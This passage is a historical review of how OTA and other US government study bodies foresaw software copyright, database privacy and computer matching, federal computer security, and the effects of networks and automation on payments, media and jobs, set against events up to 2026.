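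It also identified two problems with software patents, which had multiplied since 1981. Examiners could not easily tell whether an invention was new, because so much earlier software was secret or unpublished. Patents also took 18 to 32 months to issue, and in that time other companies might unknowingly build the same invention into their products. Critics called patents that emerged this way "landmine patents". The Supreme Court did not seriously restrict software patents until 2014, after two decades of expensive lawsuits.

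On copyright, judges did most of what OTA had thought Congress might have to do. In June 1992, a month after OTA's report, a federal appeals court told judges to filter out the parts of a program required for efficiency or compatibility and compare only what remains. That October, another court allowed a company to translate a rival's program back into readable form to learn how to make compatible games. OTA had described this practice as legally unsettled. In 1995, a third court refused copyright protection for the menu commands of Lotus's spreadsheet.

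The biggest case, which took more than ten years, concerned about 11,500 lines of Oracle's Java code that Google had copied so that programmers could use familiar commands on Android phones. In 2021, the Supreme Court ruled six to two that this was fair use, in part because those lines served to operate other programs. It did not decide whether copyright covered the lines. Stephen Breyer, who had sat on OTA's advisory panel for the 1986 study, wrote the opinion.

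## Did they foresee the loss of privacy to databases and surveillance?

In 1972 Elliot Richardson, the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare, asked an advisory committee how computer records could harm the people they described, and how to prevent that harm. The committee's members included a hospital director, two state legislators and Joseph Weizenbaum, whom CONTU later consulted. Most of them probably saw no urgency at first, but they changed their minds as they heard more than 100 witnesses.

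### The five principles of 1973

The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare's *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens* (1973) concluded that computers were making it much easier for record-keeping systems to affect people than for people to affect the systems. It proposed a Code of Fair Information Practice with five principles. According to *History of the Privacy Act of 1974*, the report was among the more significant influences on that Act. The last column of the table comes from *Electronic Record Systems and Individual Privacy*, which the Office of Technology Assessment published in June 1986.

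| Principle of 1973 | Privacy Act of 1974 | Experience by 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| No record system may be secret | Agencies must describe each system in the *Federal Register*, the government's gazette | Few ordinary citizens read it |
| People can find out what is in their records and how an organisation uses them | People may see and copy their records, with seven exemptions | Agencies granted over 96 per cent of some 2 million requests in the late 1970s, many of which people could have made without the Act |
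| No new use without consent | The same rule, with exceptions, including any "routine use" compatible with the original purpose | Agencies used this exception for many kinds of exchange |
| People can correct their records | People may ask for corrections | Requests had fallen at most agencies with large holdings |
| Organisations must keep data reliable and prevent misuse | Records must be accurate and complete enough to be fair | Of 127 agencies, 16 audited their records, and none of those sent OTA the results |

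Congress included all five principles in the Act but narrowed their reach. The committee wanted its code to cover every automated system that held personal data, including those of private companies, but the Act mainly binds federal agencies. The committee also wanted injunctions, punitive damages and class actions. Under the Act, a person who seeks damages must show that an agency acted wilfully or intentionally, which few have managed to do.

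The Senate's version of the Act would have created a privacy commission. The Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Senate Report No. 93-1183* (1974) lists a study of major data banks, including private ones, among the commission's duties. The final Act provided only for a temporary study commission, which reported in 1977, and left oversight to the President's Office of Management and Budget. That office soon had a strong interest in using personal records to save money.

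### Matching separate files

The department that had sponsored the principles was the first to test the third of them on a large scale. In November 1977 its Secretary, Joseph Califano, announced Project Match, which compared welfare rolls in 18 states and several other places with federal payrolls to find government employees who were drawing welfare fraudulently. The general counsel of the Civil Service Commission objected that employees had not supplied their details for this purpose, and that there was no reason to suspect any particular employee. The commission released its tapes anyway, arguing that the department could have obtained the data under the Freedom of Information Act. The Defense Department declared the match a new routine use. By March 1978 the project had produced 7,100 names and more information than officials could properly check.

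In a match, one agency obtains another's file, and software compares the two files record by record, generally by Social Security number, and lists the people who appear in both. Staff are then supposed to verify each "hit" by hand. In 1982 Massachusetts compared its welfare recipients with bank records and found about 600 who seemed to have too much money. It sent termination notices to about 160 of them, but more than 110 of those cases were based on errors, such as a wrong Social Security number or an account holding money in trust for a burial. Caspar Weinberger, who succeeded Richardson, had predicted this in his 1973 foreword. He feared that some uses of computers would be too simple for the problems they addressed, and that the victims would be "some of our most disadvantaged citizens".

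OTA argued in 1986 that matching was turning the government's separate files into a "de facto national database". Nobody had to build one or ask Congress for permission. Each agency kept its own files and each match had its own justification, but most of the files identified people by the same number, and agencies were connecting their computers and making matches routine. Someone who could run enough matches could assemble most of what the government knew about a person.

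The government had no overall count of matches, so OTA surveyed 142 agencies and parts of agencies. They reported 539 systems with 3.5 billion records when asked for their ten largest record systems, although the Internal Revenue Service, the Army and the Navy did not answer that question. Fifteen departments and independent agencies had carried out 553 matches between 1980 and April 1985, and the annual number had nearly tripled by 1984. The share of hits that proved accurate ranged from 0.1 to 100 per cent. Only 3 of 37 agencies had compared costs and benefits before a match. Two-thirds of the agencies that answered a question about staff had no more than one full-time privacy employee.

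OTA's central warning came late as foresight. The 1973 committee had already warned that people might use Social Security numbers to assemble dossiers from scattered systems, and had advised against linking records until strong safeguards existed. The study commission wrote in 1977 that the real danger lay in gradually connecting many small systems, each of which might seem harmless. In a 1983 Harris survey, 84 per cent of Americans thought that someone could "fairly easily" compile a master file of a person's credit, medical history, travel and buying habits. The warning therefore repeated a common concern, but OTA added new figures that Congress could use.

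### Electronic mail and the law of 1986

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Electronic Surveillance and Civil Liberties* (1985), an earlier part of the same project, looked further ahead. The federal wiretap law of 1968 protected conversations that a person could overhear, but gave little or no protection to electronic mail, which few Americans yet used. OTA identified five points where someone could intercept a message: in the sender's terminal or files, in transit, in the recipient's electronic mailbox, on a printout, and in the copies the mail company kept. One option was for Congress to protect electronic mail at every stage as strongly as a first-class letter.

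Congress passed the Electronic Communications Privacy Act a year after OTA's report, but work on the law had begun before the report came out. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986* (1986) traces the law to 1984, when Senator Patrick Leahy asked the Attorney General whether the wiretap law covered electronic mail. A hearing followed that September. Leahy, Kastenmeier and others introduced identical bills in the two houses on 19 September 1985. OTA's report came out five weeks later at a House hearing, where Fred Weingarten (1985), in *Electronic Surveillance and Civil Liberties*, praised Kastenmeier's bill on OTA's behalf.

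OTA may have had more influence than these dates suggest. Kastenmeier's subcommittee had requested the study, and its staff could have talked with OTA's while both were at work. The Senate committee also quoted OTA's finding that electronic mail was open to surveillance "legally as well as technically". But AT&T, IBM, the American Civil Liberties Union and eventually the Justice Department supported the bill, so it would probably have passed without OTA. OTA's contribution was independent evidence for a bill that other people had started.

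The Act covered electronic messages both in transit and in storage, but it gave some of them less protection than letters. Investigators needed a warrant to get a stored message up to 180 days old but could use a subpoena for an older one. The Senate committee understood that electronic mail companies often kept copies for about three months. Congress had made the same mistake about storage as Withington. Once storage became cheap, people left years of correspondence on companies' computers, most of it old enough to be obtained with a subpoena. In 2010 a federal appeals court held that the Constitution requires a warrant for stored mail. The House voted 419 to 0 in 2016 to add this requirement to the statute, but the Senate did not act.

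OTA had also pointed out that the law did not clearly protect cordless phone calls or restrict hidden video cameras. Congress left the radio part of cordless calls unprotected until 1994 and did not pass Kastenmeier's 1985 bill on video surveillance.

Weingarten made a bolder forecast in his testimony than OTA did in the report's summary. He said that surveillance had always taken so much labour that investigators reserved it for particular people. But more and more information was passing through central points in digital networks, where computers able to interpret speech and images could examine it automatically, so mass surveillance might become much easier. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed that the agency was collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk and taking internet traffic from major cables. Weingarten had described much of the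 mechanism 28 years earlier, though he did not say when it would be used. OTA had left intelligence agencies out of the study, so it gave Congress no advice on the part of the government that would carry out the most mass surveillance.

### The matching law of 1988

OTA probably did more for the second law, the *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988*. In 1986 it advised Congress to consider who should approve a match, whether to notify the people concerned, whether to require a cost-benefit analysis, and how to verify hits. The Senate had a bill by that September, when GAO, Congress's auditor, gave its view in *S. 2756, the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1986* (1986). The 1988 act dealt with all four points. A Senate subcommittee had held hearings on matching in 1982, so the act's ideas were not OTA's alone, but OTA had supplied figures that the government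 did not collect.

The Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act requires agencies to sign a written agreement and estimate the costs and savings (Ortiz, 2022). Each agency's Data Integrity Board must approve the agreement. Before an agency cuts anyone's benefits, it must verify the information and let the person contest it. This last rule could have stopped most of the mistaken notices in Massachusetts.

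These safeguards seem to have had modest effects. GAO's *Computer Matching* (1993) found that the Act had "little affected" the quality of agencies' decisions and analyses. In a later review, inspector general officials at four agencies told GAO that the approval process discouraged them from matching at all. That could mean the law prevented careless matches or useful ones.

The Act also had large exceptions, including many matches for tax collection, law enforcement and intelligence. Bacon (1988), in *House Passes Computer Matching Act (H.R. 4699) with Exemption Intact*, told the CIA's security director that the bill still contained an exception for security clearances that the agency had "worked out with the Committee". Congress exempted inspectors general in 2016. It had ended the government-wide reports on matching in 1995, and Ortiz found no central list of current programmes in 2022,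 so Congress again lacked the kind of count that OTA had made for it in 1986.

### Federal files in 2025 and 2026

On 20 March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to share and consolidate their unclassified records to eliminate "information silos" and stop waste, fraud and abuse. In the 1980s, officials gave the same reasons for matching records.

On the same day, Judge Ellen Hollander of the federal court in Maryland temporarily barred the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting group that Trump had set up, from accessing personal records at the Social Security Administration. She called its search for fraud a "fishing expedition", the same phrase critics had used for Project Match. Much of the argument concerned a Privacy Act exception for employees who need a record to do their jobs. In June 2025 the Supreme Court allowed the group access while the case continued. In January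 2026 the Justice Department told the court that members of the group had shared data through an outside company's server that the agency had not approved for that use.

Other disputes concern new uses of existing records. In April 2025 the Internal Revenue Service agreed to give immigration officers taxpayers' addresses to help them find people. The officers asked about roughly 1.28 million people, and the tax agency matched about 47,000. One federal judge in Washington declined to block the agreement in May, but another halted the sharing in November. The Department of Homeland Security also added Social Security data to a system for checking immigration status, so that states could check their voters in bulk. Texas checked more than 18 million voters this way and announced in October 2025 that 2,724 might not be citizens. County officials soon found that some of them had already given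 the state proof of citizenship, a problem similar to the one Massachusetts had found with bank account records.

These events closely match the mechanism OTA described, in which agencies kept separate files, linked them largely by Social Security number and used them for purposes people had not expected when they supplied the data. OTA expected programme officials to combine the files gradually, and put less emphasis on the possibility that a president might order the whole government to do so. A Data Integrity Board is a weak defence against such an order because its members work for the agency.

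In 1986 OTA gave Congress the option of setting up a permanent, independent privacy board, which a bill before the House would have done. Sweden had set up a data inspectorate in 1973. Congress never created a general privacy board, although it later created one to review the effect of counter-terrorism programmes on privacy. In January 2025 Trump dismissed that board's three Democratic members, leaving it without a quorum. A general board might also have lost its quorum, but it would have had decades before then to keep count of the government's files and the matches made between them.

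### The files that companies keep

The two OTA reports of 1985 and 1986 dealt mostly with federal agencies because the committees had asked about those agencies, though OTA wrote in 1985 that the extent of private electronic surveillance was unknown. Earlier bodies had paid more attention to companies. The 1973 committee wanted its code to bind them, and the 1977 study commission examined banks, insurers and credit bureaux in detail.

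The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) gave privacy an eight-page chapter in *Computer-Based National Information Systems* (1981). It expected in-home information services, electronic publishing and the automated office to cause disputes over surveillance and the secondary use of personal information. Online shops, news sites and workplace monitoring have since caused such disputes. OTA identified the problem and part of how it would arise, but did not predict when and gave it little weight. The report's overview mentioned only a "possible need for new approaches".

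These warnings did not centre on free online services paid for by advertisers, which later collected much of the data. Nor did OTA's work on tracking devices prepare Congress for the mobile phone. In 1985 it discussed the "beepers" that investigators used to follow people and goods, but most adults now carry a phone they bought themselves that can be used to track them. In 2021 a Catholic newsletter used commercially available location data to identify a senior American priest as a user of a gay dating app, and he resigned. A law based on the third principle of 1973 would have given him grounds to object to that use of his data.

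As a group, the foresight bodies raised the issue of commercial data collection early, but OTA then set it aside when its clients asked about government. Congress passed separate laws for particular kinds of record, such as credit reports in 1970 and video rentals in 1988. By the end of 2025 it had not passed a general privacy law for companies, although about twenty states had. The 1986 Act did little to restrict firms that traded in personal data, and the Senate Judiciary Committee listed the Direct Marketing Association and the credit bureau Equifax among the Act's supporters.

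Treating public and private files separately has also weakened the limits on government. Ortiz recounts that the Senate's original matching bill covered exchanges with private organisations, but the House removed them. The 1986 Act restricts what communications companies may give the authorities, but lets them disclose customer records, other than the contents of messages, to private buyers, who may resell them. An agency that would need a court order to demand someone's records can sometimes buy them. In July 2022 a House committee held hearings on federal law enforcement agencies that had bought personal data from the company LexisNexis.

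## Did they foresee insecure computer systems?

Willis Ware, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, chaired the committee that wrote the five privacy principles of 1973. He had already led a study of how to keep secrets in a computer that many people use at once. The two problems are related, because a rule about who may read a record does little good if the computer cannot enforce it.

### Ware's task force

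In the early 1960s, military installations mostly protected computers by isolating them. Each machine sat in a guarded room and ran one job at a time, so operators could clear secret material before the next job began. Time-sharing ended this arrangement because it let many people use one machine at once from distant terminals. By 1967 government installations were buying more and more time-sharing systems, although the Pentagon's security directives still prohibited using them.

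The Pentagon formed a task force that October, with members from universities, computer companies, the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. Its report, the Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970), drew on the members' expertise and on a few existing systems run by intelligence agencies. The task force concluded that current technology could protect secrets in a "closed environment", where every user had a clearance and guards protected every terminal and line, but not in an open one.

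The members expected trouble from legitimate users who exceeded their permissions, from spies on the staff and from people tapping the lines to remote terminals. They also worried that operating systems, the software that runs a computer's other programs, were too large to test exhaustively. They thought unnoticed gaps in the design were probably the most serious risk there. They described the problem and much of its mechanism accurately, but did not say when serious harm would come.

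They recommended that the Pentagon write temporary standards, fund research, let some centres run shared systems to gain experience, and find a body to certify that systems were secure. They said this body was needed immediately. The Pentagon issued a directive on computer security in 1972, but NSA's centre for evaluating commercial products did not open until the early 1980s.

A reader could have found everything in the report in a good technical library, but the Pentagon classified it because people would take it for official policy. Ware (2000), in *Security Controls for Computer Systems*, recalled that it stayed classified for nine years, until RAND republished it in 1979. He credited it with launching computer security in the Defense Department and eventually elsewhere. He was judging his own work, but *Ware to Start?*, a later paper on teaching the subject, found the report's description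 of the problem still valid about 30 years later. Civilian agencies bought many of their first shared computers during the nine years when few of their staff could have read the report.

### OTA's survey of federal agencies

OTA's 1981 study of national information systems included a chapter on security. OTA based its argument mainly on trends that were already visible, such as the spread of networks and the growing value of the data on them. By then the concern was common in Washington. GAO had criticised federal computer security in several reports since 1976, and a Senate committee had done so twice.

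The Office of Technology Assessment's *Federal Government Information Technology* (1986) added figures from the same survey of 142 agency units that OTA used to count computer matches. Since 1978, the President's budget office had required agencies to analyse the risks to their computers, screen staff and plan for breakdowns, so the survey partly measured whether they had complied. The table combines its results with GAO's 1985 review of 25 important systems at 17 agencies, which OTA also reported.

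| Measure | Result | Source of figure |
|---|---|---|
| At least one risk analysis in the past five years | 78 of 134 units (58%) | OTA |
| A contingency plan for losing a mainframe, finished or in preparation | 57% in the chapter on security, about 40% in the summary | OTA |
| A security policy for microcomputers | 37 of 139 units (27%) | OTA |
| Encryption on at least some sensitive systems | 30 of 139 units (22%) | OTA |
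| Passwords on at least some sensitive systems | 133 of 139 units (96%) | OTA |
| Adequate security training | 2 of 25 systems | GAO |
| A contingency plan that staff had tested | 9 of 25 systems | GAO |
| Every physical, technical and administrative safeguard checked | 5 of 25 systems | GAO |

OTA gives two figures for contingency plans that cannot both be right, so it is unclear whether most units had a plan. The figure for passwords probably makes security look better than it was, since security staff commonly reported that users wrote their passwords on the wall beside the terminal.

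The risk analysis that the National Bureau of Standards described in 1979 worked like an insurance calculation. If a fire in the tape room would cost $300,000 and was likely about once in 30 years, the expected loss was $10,000 a year, and a fire control system costing $5,000 a year was worth buying. The method suited fires, for which there were records. Critics pointed out that nobody could estimate the frequency of something that had never happened, and the attacks that later did the most damage had not happened before.

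Government units told the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) that they had spent $33.5 million on computer and communications security in fiscal 1985, about a quarter of 1 per cent of the $13.9 billion the government spent on information technology that year. OTA warned that the security figure was probably incomplete. It expected the true figure to be low as well, because security cost money and slowed people down, and most managers with a tight budget would rather buy better performance. The government's main retail shop for microcomputers stocked no security products and sent customers who asked for them to another branch, near the Pentagon.

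### Who should protect civilian computers?

In September 1984 President Reagan signed a directive that made NSA the government's focal point for the security of computers holding information that bore on national security, which could include unclassified information in civilian agencies. OTA counted 12 members from the national security community on the 22-member committee that would carry out the directive. The Departments of Health and Human Services, Housing and Urban Development, and the Interior had no seats on the committee.

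OTA warned in February 1986 that the committee might interpret its authority very broadly, to cover information that was sensitive for reasons of privacy or commercial competition. That warning came true faster than most of OTA's. In October John Poindexter, the President's national security adviser, signed a policy that extended protection to unclassified information affecting almost any federal interest. The White House withdrew it five months later, after Congress and private database companies objected.

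One option OTA suggested was for Congress to put a civilian agency in charge of security training and technical help for the civilian side of government. The obvious candidate was the National Bureau of Standards, but it had about nine people working on computer security, while NSA's centre had more than 200. Representative Dan Glickman had already introduced a bill to give the bureau this role, so OTA was supplying evidence for a bill that others had started, as with electronic mail. Representative Jack Brooks, who called Reagan's directive "ill-advised and potentially troublesome", chaired the committee that strengthened the bill.

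The bill became the Computer Security Act of 1987, which Reagan signed in January 1988. It divided the work as follows:

- The bureau would write standards and guidelines for unclassified federal systems, drawing on NSA's technical advice.
- NSA and the Defense Department would keep control of classified and most military systems.
- Each agency would identify its sensitive systems, write a security plan for each and train the people who used them.

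Congress did not give the bureau funding to match its responsibilities. In 1987 its computer security programme had 16 employees and a budget of about $1.1 million, compared with roughly 300 employees and $40 million for NSA's unclassified programme. In 1989 the bureau, by then called the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), agreed to set up a working group in which NSA had half the seats. Critics in Congress thought this gave NSA back much of the influence that the Act had taken away.

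OTA had explained the underlying conflict in *Defending Secrets, Sharing Data*, its October 1987 report on encryption policy. NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so it has a reason to dislike the spread of strong encryption. Banks had come to rely on a public encryption method that the National Bureau of Standards had adopted in 1977. In 1986 NSA had announced that it would stop endorsing new products that used this method and would offer designs whose workings were secret. OTA asked Congress to decide how far a defence agency should shape civilian standards. The bureau renewed the public standard in 1988.

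OTA returned to the subject in *Information Security and Privacy in Network Environments* (1994). The Clinton administration was then promoting the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while the government held spare keys. OTA found that NSA still had more say over civilian standards than Congress had intended. It also pointed out that no single organisation was responsible for security on a network of networks, which left more of the work to ordinary users.

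Hardly anyone bought the Clipper chip, but the warning about NSA's influence proved sound. After newspapers reported from Snowden's documents that NSA had deliberately weakened one of NIST's encryption standards, NIST advised people in September 2013 to stop using part of it. NIST did better when it worked in public. In 2000 it chose a replacement for the 1977 method through an open international competition, and the standard it published the next year is still used around the world.

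### Insiders, outsiders and shared flaws

The foresight bodies were right about remote access, shared networks and the government's growing dependence on computers, but less successful in weighing the threat from insiders against the threat from outsiders. In 1986 the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) reported that almost all security experts considered dishonest or disgruntled employees a much greater danger than hackers. One list of threats it adapted from two consultants put employees' mistakes first and outsiders last. OTA thought the press had exaggerated the harm done by teenage hackers, though it added that outside threats might grow as more computers were connected.

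NSA disagreed with this ranking, and in 1984 its director argued the point with a private consultant in a trade journal. NSA put outsiders first, partly because it vetted its own staff so carefully. Both threats proved serious, and each side underrated the one to which it was more vulnerable. One of NSA's worst losses came from Edward Snowden, a contractor with a clearance. Civilian agencies lost far more to outsiders. By 1986 the Office of Personnel Management and other agencies had reported weaknesses in their own computer security. In 2015 the Office disclosed that intruders had taken background-check records on 21.5 million people.

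Ware's task force thought that, for the time being, experts would have to secure each system "on a case-by-case basis". That made sense when each large installation was different. By 1986 the federal government had about 100,000 microcomputers, but the risks OTA listed for them were still those of a single office, such as missing locks, weak passwords and poor records of use. It paid little attention to the possibility that one mistake by a software company could expose all its customers at once.

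An early sign came in November 1988, when a program written by a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, disrupted about 6,000 computers on the internet. His father, a security expert at Bell Laboratories, had taken part in OTA's workshop on computer security. A much larger case came to light in December 2020. Russia's foreign intelligence service had hidden code in an update from SolarWinds, whose software many federal agencies used (GAO, 2026). Those agencies could have followed all of OTA's advice about microcomputers and still installed the update.

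OTA also missed most of the criminal business that grew around these flaws. It mentioned reports that organised crime was becoming involved in hacking, but it compared computer crimes to embezzlement, vandalism, trespass and joyriding, which a single person can commit for his own benefit. It did not describe a market in which strangers trade stolen records and hire one another.

Ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay, shows why this market was hard to foresee. An early version appeared in 1989, when its author posted infected discs to thousands of people and told them to send $189 to a post office box in Panama. He earned little, and the police soon found him. The crime became a large industry only after digital currencies gave criminals a way to collect money from strangers abroad. In May 2021 a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut down the main fuel pipeline to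 the American Southeast, and the company paid a ransom of about $4.4 million.

Even so, some of the old advice also applied to ransom attacks. An organisation with spare copies of its data and a tested plan for working without its main computers can often refuse to pay. OTA asked about both in a 1985 survey, mainly with fires and breakdowns in mind. A government that had acted on the answers would have been better prepared for ransom attacks, even though OTA had not imagined them.

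### The recommendations still open

GAO has kept the longest record of how agencies responded. In 1990 it found that agencies had carried out well under half of the measures promised in a sample of the security plans that the 1987 Act required. In 1997 it added information security to its list of government-wide high-risk problems, where it has stayed ever since. GAO says it widened the entry in 2003 to cover critical infrastructure, such as power and telephone networks, and in 2015 to cover personal information. In 2002 Congress replaced most of the 1987 Act with a law that requires a yearly review of each agency's security.

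By February 2026, GAO had made more than 4,400 cybersecurity recommendations since 2010, and agencies had yet to fully carry out more than 730 of them. GAO considered 48 of these urgent enough to need the attention of agency heads. A May 2024 count found 567 open out of 1,610, but it left out recommendations that GAO had not made public, so comparing the two counts does not show that the backlog has grown. Unpublished recommendations can be a large share of the total. GAO's *Chief Information Officer Open Recommendations* (2026) lists 95 open items on computing and security at the State Department, of which 71 were too sensitive to publish.

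Agencies have therefore acted on about five in six recommendations, a better record than the 29 years on the high-risk list suggest. The total is a poor measure of safety, though, because it counts minor and major corrections equally, and GAO keeps adding new items. GAO's *Information Security* shows 40 open recommendations from a single report of 18 November 2026 on zero trust. Under this approach, a network checks users and devices even when they are already inside it, much as if it were the open environment that Ware's task force had thought impossible to secure. For example, GAO told the Department of Agriculture that its plan had to fully identify who and what was using its systems.

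FedScoop's *Just 5 agencies have fully adopted federal zero-trust measures, GAO finds* (2026) reports that most large agencies had complete zero-trust plans, but only five had put the government's guidance into effect: Social Security, the General Services Administration, Labor, Transportation and Veterans Affairs. A month earlier, GAO had found that none of 24 agencies had fully adopted selected practices for moving to encryption that quantum computers cannot break, according to FedScoop's *Work needed to fortify systems against quantum threats, watchdog says* (2026).

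GAO can count only the weaknesses that agencies let it examine. In September 2026 it reported on the Department of Government Efficiency's access to systems at six agencies. *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) explains that GAO could not establish how far that access went or whether the group had followed security rules. Two of the agencies disputed GAO's authority to investigate.

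## How well did they foresee the internet, automation and AI themselves?

OTA was late to study computing as a whole. Congress authorised the office in 1972, a year after Intel began selling the first microprocessor. For the next nine years OTA studied only particular uses of computers, such as the tax agency's planned records system and the FBI's criminal histories. It published its first general study of computing in September 1981, a month after IBM introduced its personal computer.

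In that study, the Office of Technology Assessment expected that the kind of computer that filled whole rooms in the late 1960s would soon fit in a desk drawer, and a medium-sized one in a briefcase or even a coat pocket. It also warned that people who came to rely on electronic mail and similar systems might be unable to give them up, and that those who preferred not to use them might have no alternative. The office called for research on the risk of failure and suggested distributed databases and back-up computers.

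On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. OTA had correctly identified the problem 43 years earlier, though it did not predict when it would happen. Its remedy would have helped less than it hoped, because a spare machine running the same security program would have crashed too.

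### Electronic payments

The Office of Technology Assessment's 1982 paper on electronic payments dealt with privacy, security and fair access. The office's 1984 report, *Effects of Information Technology on Financial Services Systems*, covered banks, brokers and the retailers that had begun to compete with them. Willis Ware and Frederic Withington sat on the report's advisory panel.

Two of OTA's warnings came true. OTA wrote that computer checks would make stolen credit cards harder to use, but that a thief who had only the account number could keep using it until the owner read the next statement. Thieves later collected such numbers in bulk, including about 40 million from the retailer Target in 2013. OTA also noted that renting a car without a major credit card was very difficult, and thought that people might eventually need guaranteed access to basic financial services. In 2023 about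 5.6 million American households still had no bank account.

OTA was wrong about how concentrated the industry would become. It thought a few firms were unlikely to dominate as long as new ones could enter easily, and that cheap computing would help small firms compete. The number of American commercial banks has since fallen from about 14,500 to fewer than 4,000, and four of them hold roughly two-fifths of the industry's assets. Many of the mergers took place while it was still fairly easy to start a bank, so the forecast was wrong even under OTA's own condition.

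OTA also predicted that free checking accounts would disappear, because firms now competed on price and would charge openly for each service. Instead, free accounts became more common. Banks used them to attract customers and recovered the cost from overdraft penalties and the fees that shops pay on card purchases. OTA had overlooked how much a company can earn by giving one service away and charging for another.

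### The right effects from the wrong machine

The National Science Foundation paid for a 1982 study of home information services by the Institute for the Future, a Californian think tank. The institute expected Americans to use teletext, which sent pages of text one way to a television, and videotex, a two-way service over telephone lines or cable. It thought that by 1998 a household without the service would probably have a neighbour who had it. About a quarter of Americans were online in 1998, but they were using the internet. The internet's predecessor had fewer than 300 host computers when the study came out.

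Pew Research Center's *32 years ago, experts foresaw much of today’s digital world* compares passages from the study with later events. The study predicted that programmers, analysts and other "creative knowledge" workers would work from home at hours they chose, and that news bulletins would be tailored to each household, with no need to cover a range of subjects or be objective. It also predicted that a system bringing information into the home would send out data about what people there liked and did. It suggested that people who formed ties with distant strangers who shared their interests might drift away from their existing friends.

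These effects required only a cheap two-way link to the home and a computer at the other end that could record each request. The internet supplied both, so the effects did not depend on videotex. The forecasts were less accurate when they required institutions to change. The study described regular electronic referendums and suggested that videotex might end the two-party system. It also forecast that home banking could make branches much less important, but the number of American bank branches kept rising until 2009.

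Videotex failed in the United States, where slow speeds and the lack of a common standard held it back. The newspaper company Knight-Ridder closed its service in 1986 after losing about $50 million. France's state telephone company gave terminals away, and its Minitel network ran for thirty years. If the American government had believed the whole study, it might have paid for the wrong network, but a law on data leaving the home would have been useful whichever network people used.

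Pew Research Center lists seven successes and three failures, but it picked out striking passages and did not score the whole study.

### Platforms paid for by advertisers

In its 1990 study of communications, OTA identified five problems: unequal access, weak security, systems that could not work together, slow modernisation, and confusion over which authority should make the rules. In its 1994 study of electronic commerce, OTA favoured open networks, so that small firms could take part and no company could use its control of a technical standard to shut out rivals. These concerns were fairly close to later complaints about large internet companies.

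Google became powerful through search and advertising rather than by owning the network. Its free search attracted users, whose searches and clicks helped it improve the results and choose advertisements. It used the advertising revenue to improve its service and to pay for deals that made it the default search engine on phones and browsers, which brought in more users. It spent more than $26 billion on such deals in 2021, and in August 2024 a federal judge ruled that it had illegally maintained a monopoly. Google and Meta together took in more than $400 billion from advertising in 2024.

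OTA's staff did not foresee how much power a few companies would gain in this way. Their report came out in 1994, before the first banner advertisements appeared on the web that October, which partly excuses them. But advertising had funded American broadcasting for about seventy years. In its studies of payments and copyright, OTA had assumed that people would pay more directly for what they used, which made it harder to imagine that the largest information companies would charge most users nothing.

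### Jobs in factories

In 1964, amid fears that machines would leave millions without work, Congress created the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress. Its fourteen members included the union leader Walter Reuther, Thomas Watson Jr. of IBM and the economist Robert Solow. They reported in 1966 that output per hour had grown by about 3.2 per cent a year since 1947, compared with about 2 per cent in earlier decades, and they expected no sharp change in the next ten years. They argued that technology helped determine who lost a job, but that total demand for goods and services had far more effect on how many people were out of work.

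Events supported the commission, as unemployment fell to 3.5 per cent in 1969 and productivity growth slowed after 1973. American payrolls grew from about 64 million jobs in 1966 to about 159 million in 2025. The commission had also proposed 500,000 public service jobs and a guaranteed minimum income. Congress paid for public jobs in the 1970s, mainly because of recession, but never guaranteed an income.

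The Office of Technology Assessment's *Computerized Manufacturing Automation* (1984) covered robots, computer-aided design and machine tools that follow programmed instructions. OTA admitted that the available data supported only inferences about the direction of change in each occupation, so it did not forecast job totals.

| OTA's forecast in 1984 | What happened |
|---|---|
| No massive change in national employment in the rest of the 1980s | Factories employed about 18 million people in both 1984 and 1989 |
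| Potentially enormous effects on jobs in the long term | Factory jobs fell to about 17 million in 2000 and 11.5 million in 2010, then recovered to nearly 13 million |
| Worse unemployment in metalworking areas, especially around the Great Lakes and in the Mid-Atlantic states | Those areas lost many jobs, but so did southern towns that made furniture and textiles |
| Less work for machine operators, labourers and clerks, and more for engineers, technicians and repairers | Broadly correct |
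| Factories without production workers only a remote possibility for 10 to 15 years | Correct, and they are still rare |

The Office of Technology Assessment predicted the direction of these changes better than their cause. It soundly argued that employment in an industry depends first on how much the industry produces and only then on technology, but it compared American factories mainly with those of Japan and Europe. Imports from China caused a large share of the factory job losses after 2000. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimated that robots eliminated about 400,000 jobs between 1990 and 2007, far fewer than the more than 5 million factory jobs lost between 2000 and 2010. A government that had prepared only for robots would have retrained some of the right people, but many of the towns in trouble had few robots.

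### Offices and the delay in productivity

In *Automation of America's Offices, 1985-2000* (1985), the Office of Technology Assessment expected office workers, then about 45 per cent of American workers, to use personal computers linked in networks. It also expected organisations to capture more data at its source, so that clerks would not have to retype it. Typing has since almost vanished as a separate occupation, falling from about a million jobs in the mid-1980s to fewer than 50,000. Office support work as a whole lasted much longer, still providing about 23 million jobs in 2007 and about 18 million now.

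OTA was most perceptive about why the benefits might take time. It described three stages:

1. A company substitutes a new machine for an old one, such as a word processor for a typewriter, but keeps its old procedures. These fit the machine badly, and productivity may even fall.
2. The company adapts by changing its jobs, procedures and lines of authority, sometimes against the wishes of people who lose power.
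3. It begins to do things that the old equipment did not allow, as financial firms did when they used computers to get around the legal boundaries between banking, insurance and broking.

In 1987 Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity growth stayed low until about 1995, then roughly doubled for a decade. OTA had not said how long the delay in productivity gains would last, but it had explained the delay well two years before Solow's remark made the puzzle famous.

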